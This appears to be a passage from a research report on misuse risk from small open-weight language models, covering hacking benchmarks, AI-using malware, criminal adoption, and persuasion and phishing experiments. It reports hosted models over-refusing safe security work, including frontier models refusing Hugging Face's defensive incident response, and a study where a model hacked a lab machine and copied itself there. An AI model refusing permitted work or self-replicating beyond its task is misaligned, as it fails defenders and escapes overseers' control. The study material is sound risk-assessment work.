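Another way to measure progress is to track the size of the smallest model that reaches a given level of performance. Puri found that the size needed for a mean score of 35 percent on a set of language benchmarks fell tenfold in a year. An older comparison gives a similar rate. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had 540 billion parameters, Scientific American reported. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters could do it, a 142-fold reduction, or about twelvefold a year.

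These rates describe levels that were already far below the frontier by the end of the period, so they do not imply that next year's 30-billion-parameter models will match today's 300-billion-parameter ones at everything. The first models to reach a level also tend to be inefficient, which leaves a lot of room for early efficiency gains. According to Epoch AI, developers of open-weight models have roughly tripled the training data per active parameter each year since 2022, and gains made this way require more training each time. Tuning to benchmarks also affects these trends by letting a smaller model reach the fixed score without a matching gain in ability.

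Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tracked the share of questions that local models could handle. It rose from 23.2 percent in 2023 to 71.3 percent in 2025. This is good evidence of progress on ordinary questions, but three features of the study limit what it says about the frontier:

- Each test consisted of a single question and answer, with no long conversation or multi-step task.
- For chat questions, the researchers judged the local answers against those of another open-weight model. A local model could succeed without matching the best hosted one.
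- The 2025 figure is close to the average for gpt-oss-120B, which counted as local but does not fit on a gaming card.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, held the hardware fixed and tracked the smartest open-weight model that would run on a top MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best such model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. By the end, that much memory was barely necessary, since Qwen3.6-27B scored 46 and took up 15 gigabytes, while the top-scoring model took up 81.

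The article's conclusion that local intelligence doubled every 10.7 months reads too much into the numbers. An index score of 40 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. The series is also not a strict record of the best model available, since it falls from 16 in October 2024 to 14 in March 2025 even though the earlier model would still have run on the laptop. The scores come from full-precision models on servers, and the author estimates that 4-bit copies of ordinary models score 1 to 3 points lower.

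Prices have fallen at a comparable speed. The price of using a model with a solid MMLU score dropped from $20 per million tokens in 2022 to 7 cents in 2024, according to RTInsights' *The State of AI*. That averages about a 17-fold fall each year, while a more usual estimate for a fixed benchmark score is 5- to 10-fold. Prices are an indirect measure of efficiency because competition between providers can lower them too. Cheaper hosted models also weaken one reason for someone intent on misuse to run a small model at home.

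### Long tasks and slow answers

Some of the largest differences between models don't show up on short benchmark questions. FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark, asks agents to make changes to real software projects and grades whether a maintainer would accept the result. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 46 percent of tasks and the best open-weight model on 28 percent. The gap was much wider on a set of scientific research tasks that agents carry out from the command line. GPT-6 Astra completed 63 percent, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 percent, and the best open-weight model 13 percent. Most open-weight models completed less than 10 percent.

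Those open-weight leaders are mostly far larger than anything that fits on a gaming graphics card. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how far small models lag on long private tasks. The lag is probably longer than the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found with short tests, because small errors compound over many steps and small models know fewer of the facts that such tasks require. On a private knowledge test that rewards correct answers and penalizes invented ones, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Qwen3.8-27B scored −6, which means Qwen's penalties outweighed its correct answers.

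Small models also depend on long reasoning for their best scores. Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.8-27B 20 points at its highest reasoning setting, 18 at medium, 16 at low and 10 with reasoning turned off. On a home computer, the extra text can mean a long wait. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) reports that a 17-gigabyte version running on his own machines took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, using about 22,000 tokens of reasoning for a drawing of about 3,000 tokens. A benchmark would count this as a success without measuring the wait. The delay may not matter to someone who wants hundreds of drafts of a message overnight, but it matters more in a live conversation, where the other person expects an answer within seconds.

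### Why a steady lag still means rising capability

A constant lag can sound reassuring, as if small models were staying in their place. But they stay a fixed time behind a frontier that keeps moving. If F(t) is the frontier's level at time t and L is the lag, the level of small models is:

S(t) = F(t − L)

As long as the lag L stays constant, small models improve exactly as fast as the frontier did L months earlier. Epoch AI's data for GPQA Diamond show this pattern. The smaller models in the table each have about 32 billion parameters and fit on a current top gaming graphics card.

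| Frontier model | Score | Date | Smaller model | Score | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | Feb 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B | 47% | Sep 2024 | 6.6 months |
| o1-mini (high) | 62% | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 62% | Jan 2025 | 4.3 months |
| o1 | 75% | Dec 2024 | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 74% | Jul 2025 | 7.3 months |

The lag fluctuated over ten months without a clear trend. During that time, the best score for a model that can run on a private machine rose from 47 to 74 percent.

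The gap in what models can do can widen even when the lag in months stays constant. In Mozilla's figures for task length, the longest task that hosted models can complete about half the time has doubled roughly every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, open-weight models can manage tasks 2^(−4.4/5.5), or 57 percent, as long. When hosted models reach 12 hours, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, open-weight models can manage about 7. One doubling later, the figures are 24 and 14 hours, and the difference has grown from 5 hours to 10. A small model ten months behind would manage about 3.4 hours when the frontier is at 12, if its lag on long tasks were no worse than on the ECI.

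Researchers disagree about whether the lag will last. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) argues that each additional dollar of training brings less improvement, so models trained on modest budgets will approach the best ones. Its model compares a leading developer, whose computing grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one using the same kind of data. The argument is about the cost of training, not the memory needed to run a model, but diminishing returns would also help developers of small models. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, expects perpetual catch-up instead, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The wider gaps on newer, harder tests fit that view better so far, though returns may still diminish on old tests, since a model cannot score above 100 percent.

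How much the gap between small models and the strongest ones matters depends on the misuse. Writing a convincing message in fluent English takes a certain level of skill, and small models that reach it can still write such messages however much frontier models improve. When attackers compete with defenders, the difference between their models also matters, because defenders may have access to the stronger one. For abilities that only frontier models have today, the time small models take to catch up also gives a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare.

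## Malicious code

Some small models can now find known software flaws and show that they are real, but attackers known to have used AI have mostly relied on hosted models. Malicious code, or malware, is software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on, for example by stealing passwords. Ransomware, a common kind, encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. Many attacks also need an exploit, code that uses a flaw (a vulnerability) in someone else's software to do something the owner never allowed.

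### Why coding skill is hard to divide

Most of the code in malware does ordinary things. Ransomware and backup programs both have to list files, encrypt them and send data across a network, so nobody can tell from a request for one of these functions which program it will go into. The finished program is malicious if it runs on someone's computer without permission, and reading the code doesn't reveal whether the owner agreed.

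Defenders need exploits too, even though exploits seem easier to single out as malicious. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems, and software maintainers want proof, such as a working exploit, that a reported bug is real. Removing exploits from a model's training data therefore makes the model less useful to defenders as well.

A model can save an attacker time at most stages of an operation. It can search a program's code for vulnerabilities, help turn one into an exploit, write and debug the malware, and suggest what to do next inside a network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers most often use models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Models can also sort stolen files. *LLMs & Ransomware* (December 2025), by the security company research team SentinelLABS, gives the example of a Russian-speaking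 criminal who doesn't know that "Fatura" is Turkish for "invoice" but can use a model to search for financial documents in any language.

These jobs differ greatly in difficulty. Picking out the invoices in a folder is a short language task, which suits a small model. Breaking into a company's network can take dozens of steps that depend on one another, and small models are least reliable at that kind of work.

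### Telling low-risk requests from high-risk ones

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested whether models help with safe security work and refuse the rest. They collected 430 tasks based on vulnerable software and gave ten models three separate requests for each one:

1. Find and explain a vulnerability in the code.
2. Produce a proof of concept, meaning an input or short procedure that shows the vulnerability is real.
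3. Produce an exploit that achieves an attacker's goal, such as retrieving private information.

The researchers counted every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept were harder to classify, because some only crash a program and others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that needed less work to become an attack. The researchers treated scores of 1 and 2 as safe and 3 and 4 as risky, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5 percent of the time, and in about 18 percent of comparisons one expert's score meant safe and the other's meant risky.

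Five of the seven hosted models refused every proof of concept and every exploit. They also refused some of the analysis, and between 28 and 62 percent of safe requests overall. The other two hosted models complied more often but barely distinguished between levels of risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4 percent of the low-risk proofs of concept and 13 percent of the high-risk ones, and no other model's refusal rate rose more with risk. Claude Opus 4.8 refused low-risk proofs of concept more often than high-risk ones, at 93 percent and 76 percent.

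The researchers combined both kinds of error into one score:

refusal quality = share of safe requests accepted + share of risky requests refused − 1

A model that simply helped with all analysis and refused everything else would accept 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuse all the risky ones, scoring 0.733. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724.

The three open-weight models almost never refused. Of 1,290 requests each, GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five and MiMo V2.6 Pro ten. On tasks the researchers could check automatically, these models completed 59 to 64 percent of the risky requests, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 22 percent for Opus 4.8. Their lead comes from refusing less often as well as from skill. All three ran on hosting companies' servers, and GLM 5.3's predecessor is far too large for a gaming graphics card, so the scores are poor evidence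 of what a gaming computer can do.

Excessive refusal hinders defenders. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Frontier models refused some of the defensive work when Hugging Face tried to use them in its response, so the company switched to open-weight models that it hosted itself.

Of the hosted models' refusals, 99.5 percent came from filters that the provider runs around the model rather than from the models themselves. Downloaded models do not come with such filters.

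### The AI Security Institute's tests

In tests published in July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests through most of 2025. The 2026 tests covered two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short tasks and simulated networks.

The 70 short tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, and 8 as requiring more than ten years of security experience. The rest fall in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which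 came out five months before it.

AISI uses the simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a long attack without help. One represents a company with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the leading models at hacking even when it came out. AISI gives these results less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. A stall is also hard to interpret, since the model may lack the skill for a particular step or may lose track of a long plan.

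The open-weight models were cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

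The networks contained no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Each attack also began with the intruder already inside the network. A security team that noticed the early steps could cut off a real intruder long before step 11, so the results are better evidence of technical skill than of success against a well-defended company.

Neither open-weight model was small. Even the lighter "Flash" version of DeepSeek V4 has 284 billion parameters. The lag AISI measured therefore applies to attackers who can rent or buy servers.

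### Tests of models that fit on a home computer

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Alicante published *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, a test of much smaller models. They gave each model the source code of a real program and a description of a known vulnerability. The model had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. Such an input is a proof of concept, and most attacks would need much more work.

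The researchers ran twelve versions of Alibaba's Qwen models three times on each of ten tasks. The models succeeded in 85 percent of runs on the six easier tasks, two of which accepted almost any input, and in 19 percent of runs on the four harder ones. The table gives the results for seven of the versions.

| Model | Precision | Memory for weights | Easier tasks solved (of 18 runs) | Harder tasks solved (of 12 runs) |
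|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 16-bit | 8 GB | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16-bit | 18 GB | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4-bit | 14 GB | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8-bit | 27 GB | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 16-bit | 54 GB | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16-bit | 54 GB | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8-bit | 27 GB | 13 | 8 |

Newer models did much better than older ones of the same size. In about half a year, the 27-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision went from 1 success in 12 runs on the harder tasks to 8. The 16-bit version of Qwen3.8 succeeded in only four, partly because it was slower and hit the two-hour limit in seven runs. With only 12 runs per model, the exact numbers are uncertain, but the trend across the three generations is clear.

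All the models ran on a card with 96 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the top gaming card. Most owners of a gaming card would need a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8, which the study did not test. Quantizing Qwen3.5 to 4 bits did not hurt its results, so Qwen3.8 would plausibly also keep most of its ability.

The models were better at identifying flaws than at demonstrating them. In almost every run the researchers examined, including failed ones, the model correctly identified the vulnerable part of the program and what was wrong with it. Failed runs usually went wrong when the model built the input to demonstrate the flaw. In nearly half of the runs where the model submitted anything, the first try succeeded, but from the third try onward each attempt had only about a 3 percent chance of success. In one run, the model submitted 243 different files that all contained the same formatting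 mistake.

Models that fit on a phone or a cheap laptop do far worse. Nordio and Lotto (2026), in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, tested two of Google's Gemma 4 models that need less than 6 gigabytes of memory. The tasks came from picoCTF, a security competition designed for high school students. The smaller model solved 14 percent of them in one try and the larger one 25 percent. With five tries, they solved 25 and 41 percent.

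Finding a vulnerability without a description is a different skill. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, asked ten models to find 95 real vulnerabilities that an AI system from their company, AISLE, had already discovered in widely used software. Each model scanned the relevant code four times:

| Model | Total parameters | Vulnerabilities found (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | undisclosed (hosted) | 65 |
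| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 62 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 52 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 35 billion | 50 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 21 billion | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 38 |

The 35-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as one model more than three times its size and clearly better than another. However, the researchers told the models which files to examine, typically about 900 lines of code in total, so the test left out most of the searching. All the hosted models came from their developers' cheaper ranges, and no frontier model was tested as a searcher. The models also reported three to four findings for every target vulnerability they found, which someone would have to check. Eleven vulnerabilities were missed by every model when the models had background notes on the code, and nine of those were in programs written in C, the language of much of the internet's basic infrastructure.

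In both studies, small models found or solved more when they could try again. Someone running a model at home pays only for electricity, so repeated attempts cost little. The Alicante results suggest that retrying helps much less on hard problems, where a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

Complete attacks have been harder for small models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters. Given ten attempts at each task, the model solved 10 of 40 professional-level competition problems but did not fully take over any of ten practice machines. It completed 41 percent of the intermediate steps on average, even though the testers gave it the answer whenever it failed a step. Three larger open-weight models from 2025 also failed to take over any of the machines.

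A newer model got further against easier targets. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B broke into a deliberately vulnerable, undefended laboratory machine and set up a working copy of itself there in 33 percent of runs. On a similar test, GPT-5.4 also succeeded in 33 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81 percent.

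### Malware that uses a model while it runs

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware. The program, PromptLock, used gpt-oss-20B to write parts of its code during an attack. ESET had found it on a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. The company had seen no sign of its use against a victim, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*. Infosecurity Magazine later reported that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, whose researchers had uploaded it during testing. The prototype showed that a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card could write parts of a ransomware program's code during an attack.

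In 2025, APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described it as the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL collected documents and information about the victim's computer, using commands written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After quantization, that model would fit on a gaming graphics card, but PROMPTSTEAL reached it through Hugging Face's online service, so its operators depended on a company that could have cut them off.

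Both programs used their models for the simple task of generating commands to copy files, which programmers have long written into malware themselves. Generating new commands each time could make each attack look slightly different and therefore harder to detect, as an ESET researcher told CyberScoop, but only if the attackers implemented it well.

### What criminals choose to use

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (March 2026) found that criminals of all skill levels were interested in running their own models to avoid moderation, account bans and surveillance, but few had got good results. Forum members estimated that a useful setup would cost between $5,000 and $50,000 and complained that the models made things up. One established seller of hacking tools concluded that running models locally was "more of a burden than something productive". Even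 people with openly malicious aims kept returning to commercial services.

VoidLink, the most advanced AI-built malware that Check Point Research had seen, was also made with a commercial service. It is a toolkit for controlling compromised Linux systems, with more than 30 add-on modules. One developer built it with a paid coding tool from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, though it looked like the work of a professional team. The development plan covered 30 weeks of work for three teams, but the developer had a working version with more than 88,000 lines of code after about a week. The speed came from an experienced security programmer directing a strong model, so the case doesn't show what a beginner could do.

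*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of evidence, drawing on a database of more than 100 million posts and messages from underground forums and chat channels. AI had done little to disrupt the technical side of cybercrime. Skilled members used it as other programmers do, to check for errors and look up routine code. Beginners got little out of coding assistants because they could already obtain ready-made scripts and tools. Most of those who adopted AI used mainstream products, and the clearest effects were in areas that criminals had already automated, such as networks of fake accounts. The study covers the ordinary criminal underground, and the researchers caution that organized crime groups and governments may behave differently.

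Both studies came out before the best small models of 2026, so criminals may have changed their minds since. Reports from the second half of the year show heavier use of AI, but much of it involves models running on other people's computers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzed logs that Cisco's security researchers had collected from attackers' machines. Use was growing quickly, and what attackers achieved depended largely on the skills they already had. Beginners produced malicious programs that worked but did little and were hard to improve, while experts built sophisticated ones. The logs came from tools that use cloud models, so they can't be used to count how many attackers had switched to local ones.

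In September, TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) described malware that queries four AI services before choosing its next action. A month later, Markovic's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) reported that attackers were taking over AI models that their owners had left exposed and using them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. Criminals can thus use a model without buying hardware or opening an account. In November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described a single operator who had used 12 AI agents against organizations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. These cases suggest that attacks are becoming more automated, but they don't establish that criminals now get useful results from small models on their own machines.

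### Faster crime or a new kind of crime

SentinelLABS argues that language models are speeding up ransomware crime without transforming it. Its researchers saw that gangs could work faster, at greater volume and in more languages, but they saw no new category of attack. They warned against reading too much into a few dramatic cases, since the evidence comes mostly from AI companies' own reports and sometimes from victims who find traces of AI use. As an example of hype, they described an exploit that caused alarm in December 2025 until researchers found that a model had written it and that it didn't work.

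Speed alone can change the outcome of an attack, though. If attackers need weeks to turn a published fix into an exploit, most users have time to update first, but GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox were ready before users had the updates. Faster work also lets one person do what used to take a team, as VoidLink's developer did.

Some of the evidence behind the report is also out of date. SentinelLABS wrote that credible cases of AI-developed exploits for newly disclosed vulnerabilities were scarce. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified the first criminal exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability that it believed was developed with AI. The exploit worked only for attackers who already had a victim's password. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first. Google was highly confident that they had used an AI model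 but did not think it was Gemini.

Criminals may also be better at hiding their use of AI than researchers are at finding it. Check Point Research learned how VoidLink was made only because its developer accidentally exposed internal files. The most capable attackers post less on forums, so studies of forums probably underestimate them.

These objections are stronger for large models than for small ones. No case that goes beyond acceleration is known to have involved a model on consumer hardware, so "accelerator" still fits the evidence for small models. But SentinelLABS also predicts that the best-resourced gangs will move to self-hosted models once these work well enough. Its forecasts cover 12 to 24 months, so this could still happen by the end of 2027.

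### What small models add for different attackers

The marginal risk of small models depends on who the attacker is.

Beginners gain little from small models at present. They can already get ready-made tools, often with customer support, and a model that fails most exercises designed for high school students is a poor substitute. Larger local models are more capable, but beginners still have to judge whether the output works and fix it when it doesn't. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers value the friendships and status they gain from learning with others, which they can't get from a private model.

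Skilled criminals have more to gain from small models, mainly because they can run them privately. Hosted services are more capable, but their providers can detect misuse. In August 2025, for instance, Anthropic exposed a criminal operation that had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. But skilled criminals who can afford to rent a server can also avoid the developer's monitoring by running a larger open-weight model, which is much more capable than a small one. Small models therefore add only a modest risk from this group, though that risk is likely to grow as small models improve.

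Governments gain least from small models because they employ experts and can run the largest open-weight models on their own servers. They might still want a small model for work inside a network with no outside connection.

Meta applied a version of the marginal-risk test before it released its 32-billion-parameter model. It compared the model with three popular open-weight models, found that it was generally no better at hacking, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. The baseline models were much larger, so the comparison did not account for the possible harm from making similar skills available on cheaper hardware. The testers also did not retrain the model for attacks, as a malicious user could.

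Using the same models for defense lowers the net risk, but only for organizations that check their code for vulnerabilities and fix what they find. Studies could measure the added risk better by giving groups of similar skill a small local model, a hosted model or only conventional tools, and comparing what each group manages to do. None of the studies described here did this.

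## Persuasive text and conversation

Small models are better suited to persuasion than to hacking, because a short message doesn't depend on a long chain of correct steps. In experiments, models that fit on a laptop have written political messages about as persuasive as those from the best hosted models of their day. With extra training, a system built on an 8-billion-parameter model was also as persuasive in conversation as a leading hosted model. But participants were paid to read and reply. Outside experiments, finding people who will listen is usually harder than writing something persuasive. Fraud is partly an exception, because a scammer can profit from a handful of victims.

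### How researchers measure persuasion

A typical experiment asks people how strongly they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, then randomly assigns them to a treatment or control group. The treatment group reads a persuasive message or talks to a model that argues for the statement. The control group gets no message, or talks to a model about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If the treatment group's average is 58 and the control group's is 50, the persuasive effect is 8 percentage points. The control group lets researchers separate the effect of the message from the effects of the day's news or of answering the same question twice. Some experiments skip the first survey, since random assignment makes the groups similar on average.

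An effect of 8 points is an average in which everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot. It does not mean that 8 percent of people changed sides. Other studies report effects in standard deviations, which compare the shift with how much people's opinions normally differ. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the range to a position ahead of about 64 percent of people.

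### Single messages

In April and May 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 720 messages from 24 language models on 25,982 US adults for *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). Each 150- to 250-word message argued for a position on one of ten issues, such as immigration or healthcare. The researchers also wrote their own messages for comparison.

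A model of average size for the study, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. In the main analysis, the effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so a tenfold increase in size was worth:

1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points

On a logarithmic curve fitted to the data, going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion added as much persuasiveness as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. A curve that flattened sooner fitted even better. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion.

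Direct comparisons between models provide better evidence about small ones. In Hackenburg's study, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B was not significantly less persuasive than either of the leading hosted models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages. Puri cites the study as showing that 7-billion-parameter models beat a human comparison group, but the evidence supports only a tie.

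The researchers also looked for reasons why larger models were more persuasive. Message length, readability, and moral and emotional language did not predict how persuasive a model was. Only task completion did, meaning that the messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The best hosted models already had perfect scores on this, which would explain why even larger models gained so little. This analysis was exploratory and can't establish the cause. If this explanation is right, though, single-message persuasion needs only basic skill, and small models have become much better at following instructions since 2024.

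### Conversations

A model has more room to persuade in a conversation because it can answer objections. In the largest study of this, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments involving 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

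In the *Science* study, GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by about 9 points in conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The *Science* study was far larger, so it could detect smaller differences.

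Scale again had a modest effect. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute.

The most important result for small models concerns Llama 3.1 8B, which fits on an ordinary laptop because it needs about 4 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter. The preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that post-training for persuasion raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. The training used a form of reward modeling, a common way to steer a model toward a chosen goal. The published version also concludes that the small model became at least as persuasive as the August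 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The table compares these Llama results with the hosted models' results from the last of the study's three experiments. The Llama results come from an earlier experiment, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

| Model | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary chat training | about 6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, persuasion post-training | about 9 points |
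| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 points |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 points |

The University of Oxford's announcement, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), quotes Hackenburg as saying that "very small" models can be made as persuasive as "massive, proprietary AI systems". The small model matched one version of GPT-4o, but the March 2025 version was clearly more persuasive. The small model's system also relied on a version of GPT-4o during the conversations, and on data from tens of thousands of earlier conversations with paid participants. The result therefore doesn't show that a small model running on a laptop without hosted services could be as persuasive, and few attackers could run experiments on that scale.

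Before the special training, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 6 points, which made it two-thirds as persuasive as the improved version and about as persuasive as a written message from GPT-4o. That score may be a better guide to what an ordinary user could run. The model dates from 2024, and today's small models are better at most tasks. They may be more persuasive too, but nobody seems to have tested them in a comparable experiment.

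### Personal details and false claims

Tailoring arguments to each person, a widely feared method of AI persuasion, added only 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points in the *Science* study. No method of personalizing added more than one point. The researchers gave some models participants' own explanations of their views, and gave others details such as age and party as well.

The number of checkable claims a model made mattered more. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Across all conditions tested, the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

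But only 81 percent of the claims were accurate according to fact-checks, and the share tended to fall as models became more persuasive. The post-training that made the Llama models more persuasive lowered the share by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to emphasize facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive conditions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

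False claims seem to be a side effect of making many claims rather than what makes a model persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but not more persuasive.

Among models with the same post-training, the smaller ones were also less accurate. More than 30 percent of the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's claims were wrong. Few people will check claims during a private nine-minute conversation, so a manipulator may lose little by using a small model there, but opponents can find and point out the mistakes in a public post.

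### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters less if people don't act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Together, the experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people.

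The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. In the first experiment, the two effects had a correlation of 0.05, practically zero, across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

This weakens the case for treating the 9-point result as a measure of danger. A small model that is good at changing minds may be no better at getting people to vote, donate or protest. But an operation that wants to mobilize people who already agree with it may not need an especially persuasive model. All eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment raised petition signing, by 16 to 24 points. However, the experiment used only frontier models, and signing a petition takes little effort, so nobody knows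 how far the results apply to small models or to harder actions.

Studies of voters have found smaller effects. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. People tend to have firmer views about a famous candidate than about an unfamiliar policy.

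### Phishing emails

Phishing requires a different kind of persuasion. The reader only has to mistake a message for a genuine one and click, not change a belief about the world. Targeted phishing, or spear phishing, uses details about the recipient to make this more likely. A person used to have to spend time writing each of these emails.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) tested four sets of emails on 101 people. In the control group, 12 percent clicked the link. The rate was 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for emails that AI produced on its own, and 56 percent when a person helped the AI. With only about 25 people per group, a measured rate of 54 percent could reflect a true rate from about 35 to 73 percent. The experiment is good evidence that the targeted emails drew more clicks than the control emails, but it was too small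 to show that AI and the experts were equally effective. The study also estimated that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

The 2024 preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* had already reported the same click rates, so models that are now old wrote the emails. Puri identifies the model as Claude 3.5 and notes that several open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a ranking based on users' preferences. Small models can therefore plausibly write such emails now, but the argument is indirect because the ranking is not based on phishing emails.

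A much larger field experiment confirms that personal details make phishing more effective. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent simulated phishing messages to about 7,700 people for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Personalization raised the click rate by a factor of 2.4 and cost almost nothing, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that took part in the study. Its headline rounds the increase up to three times.

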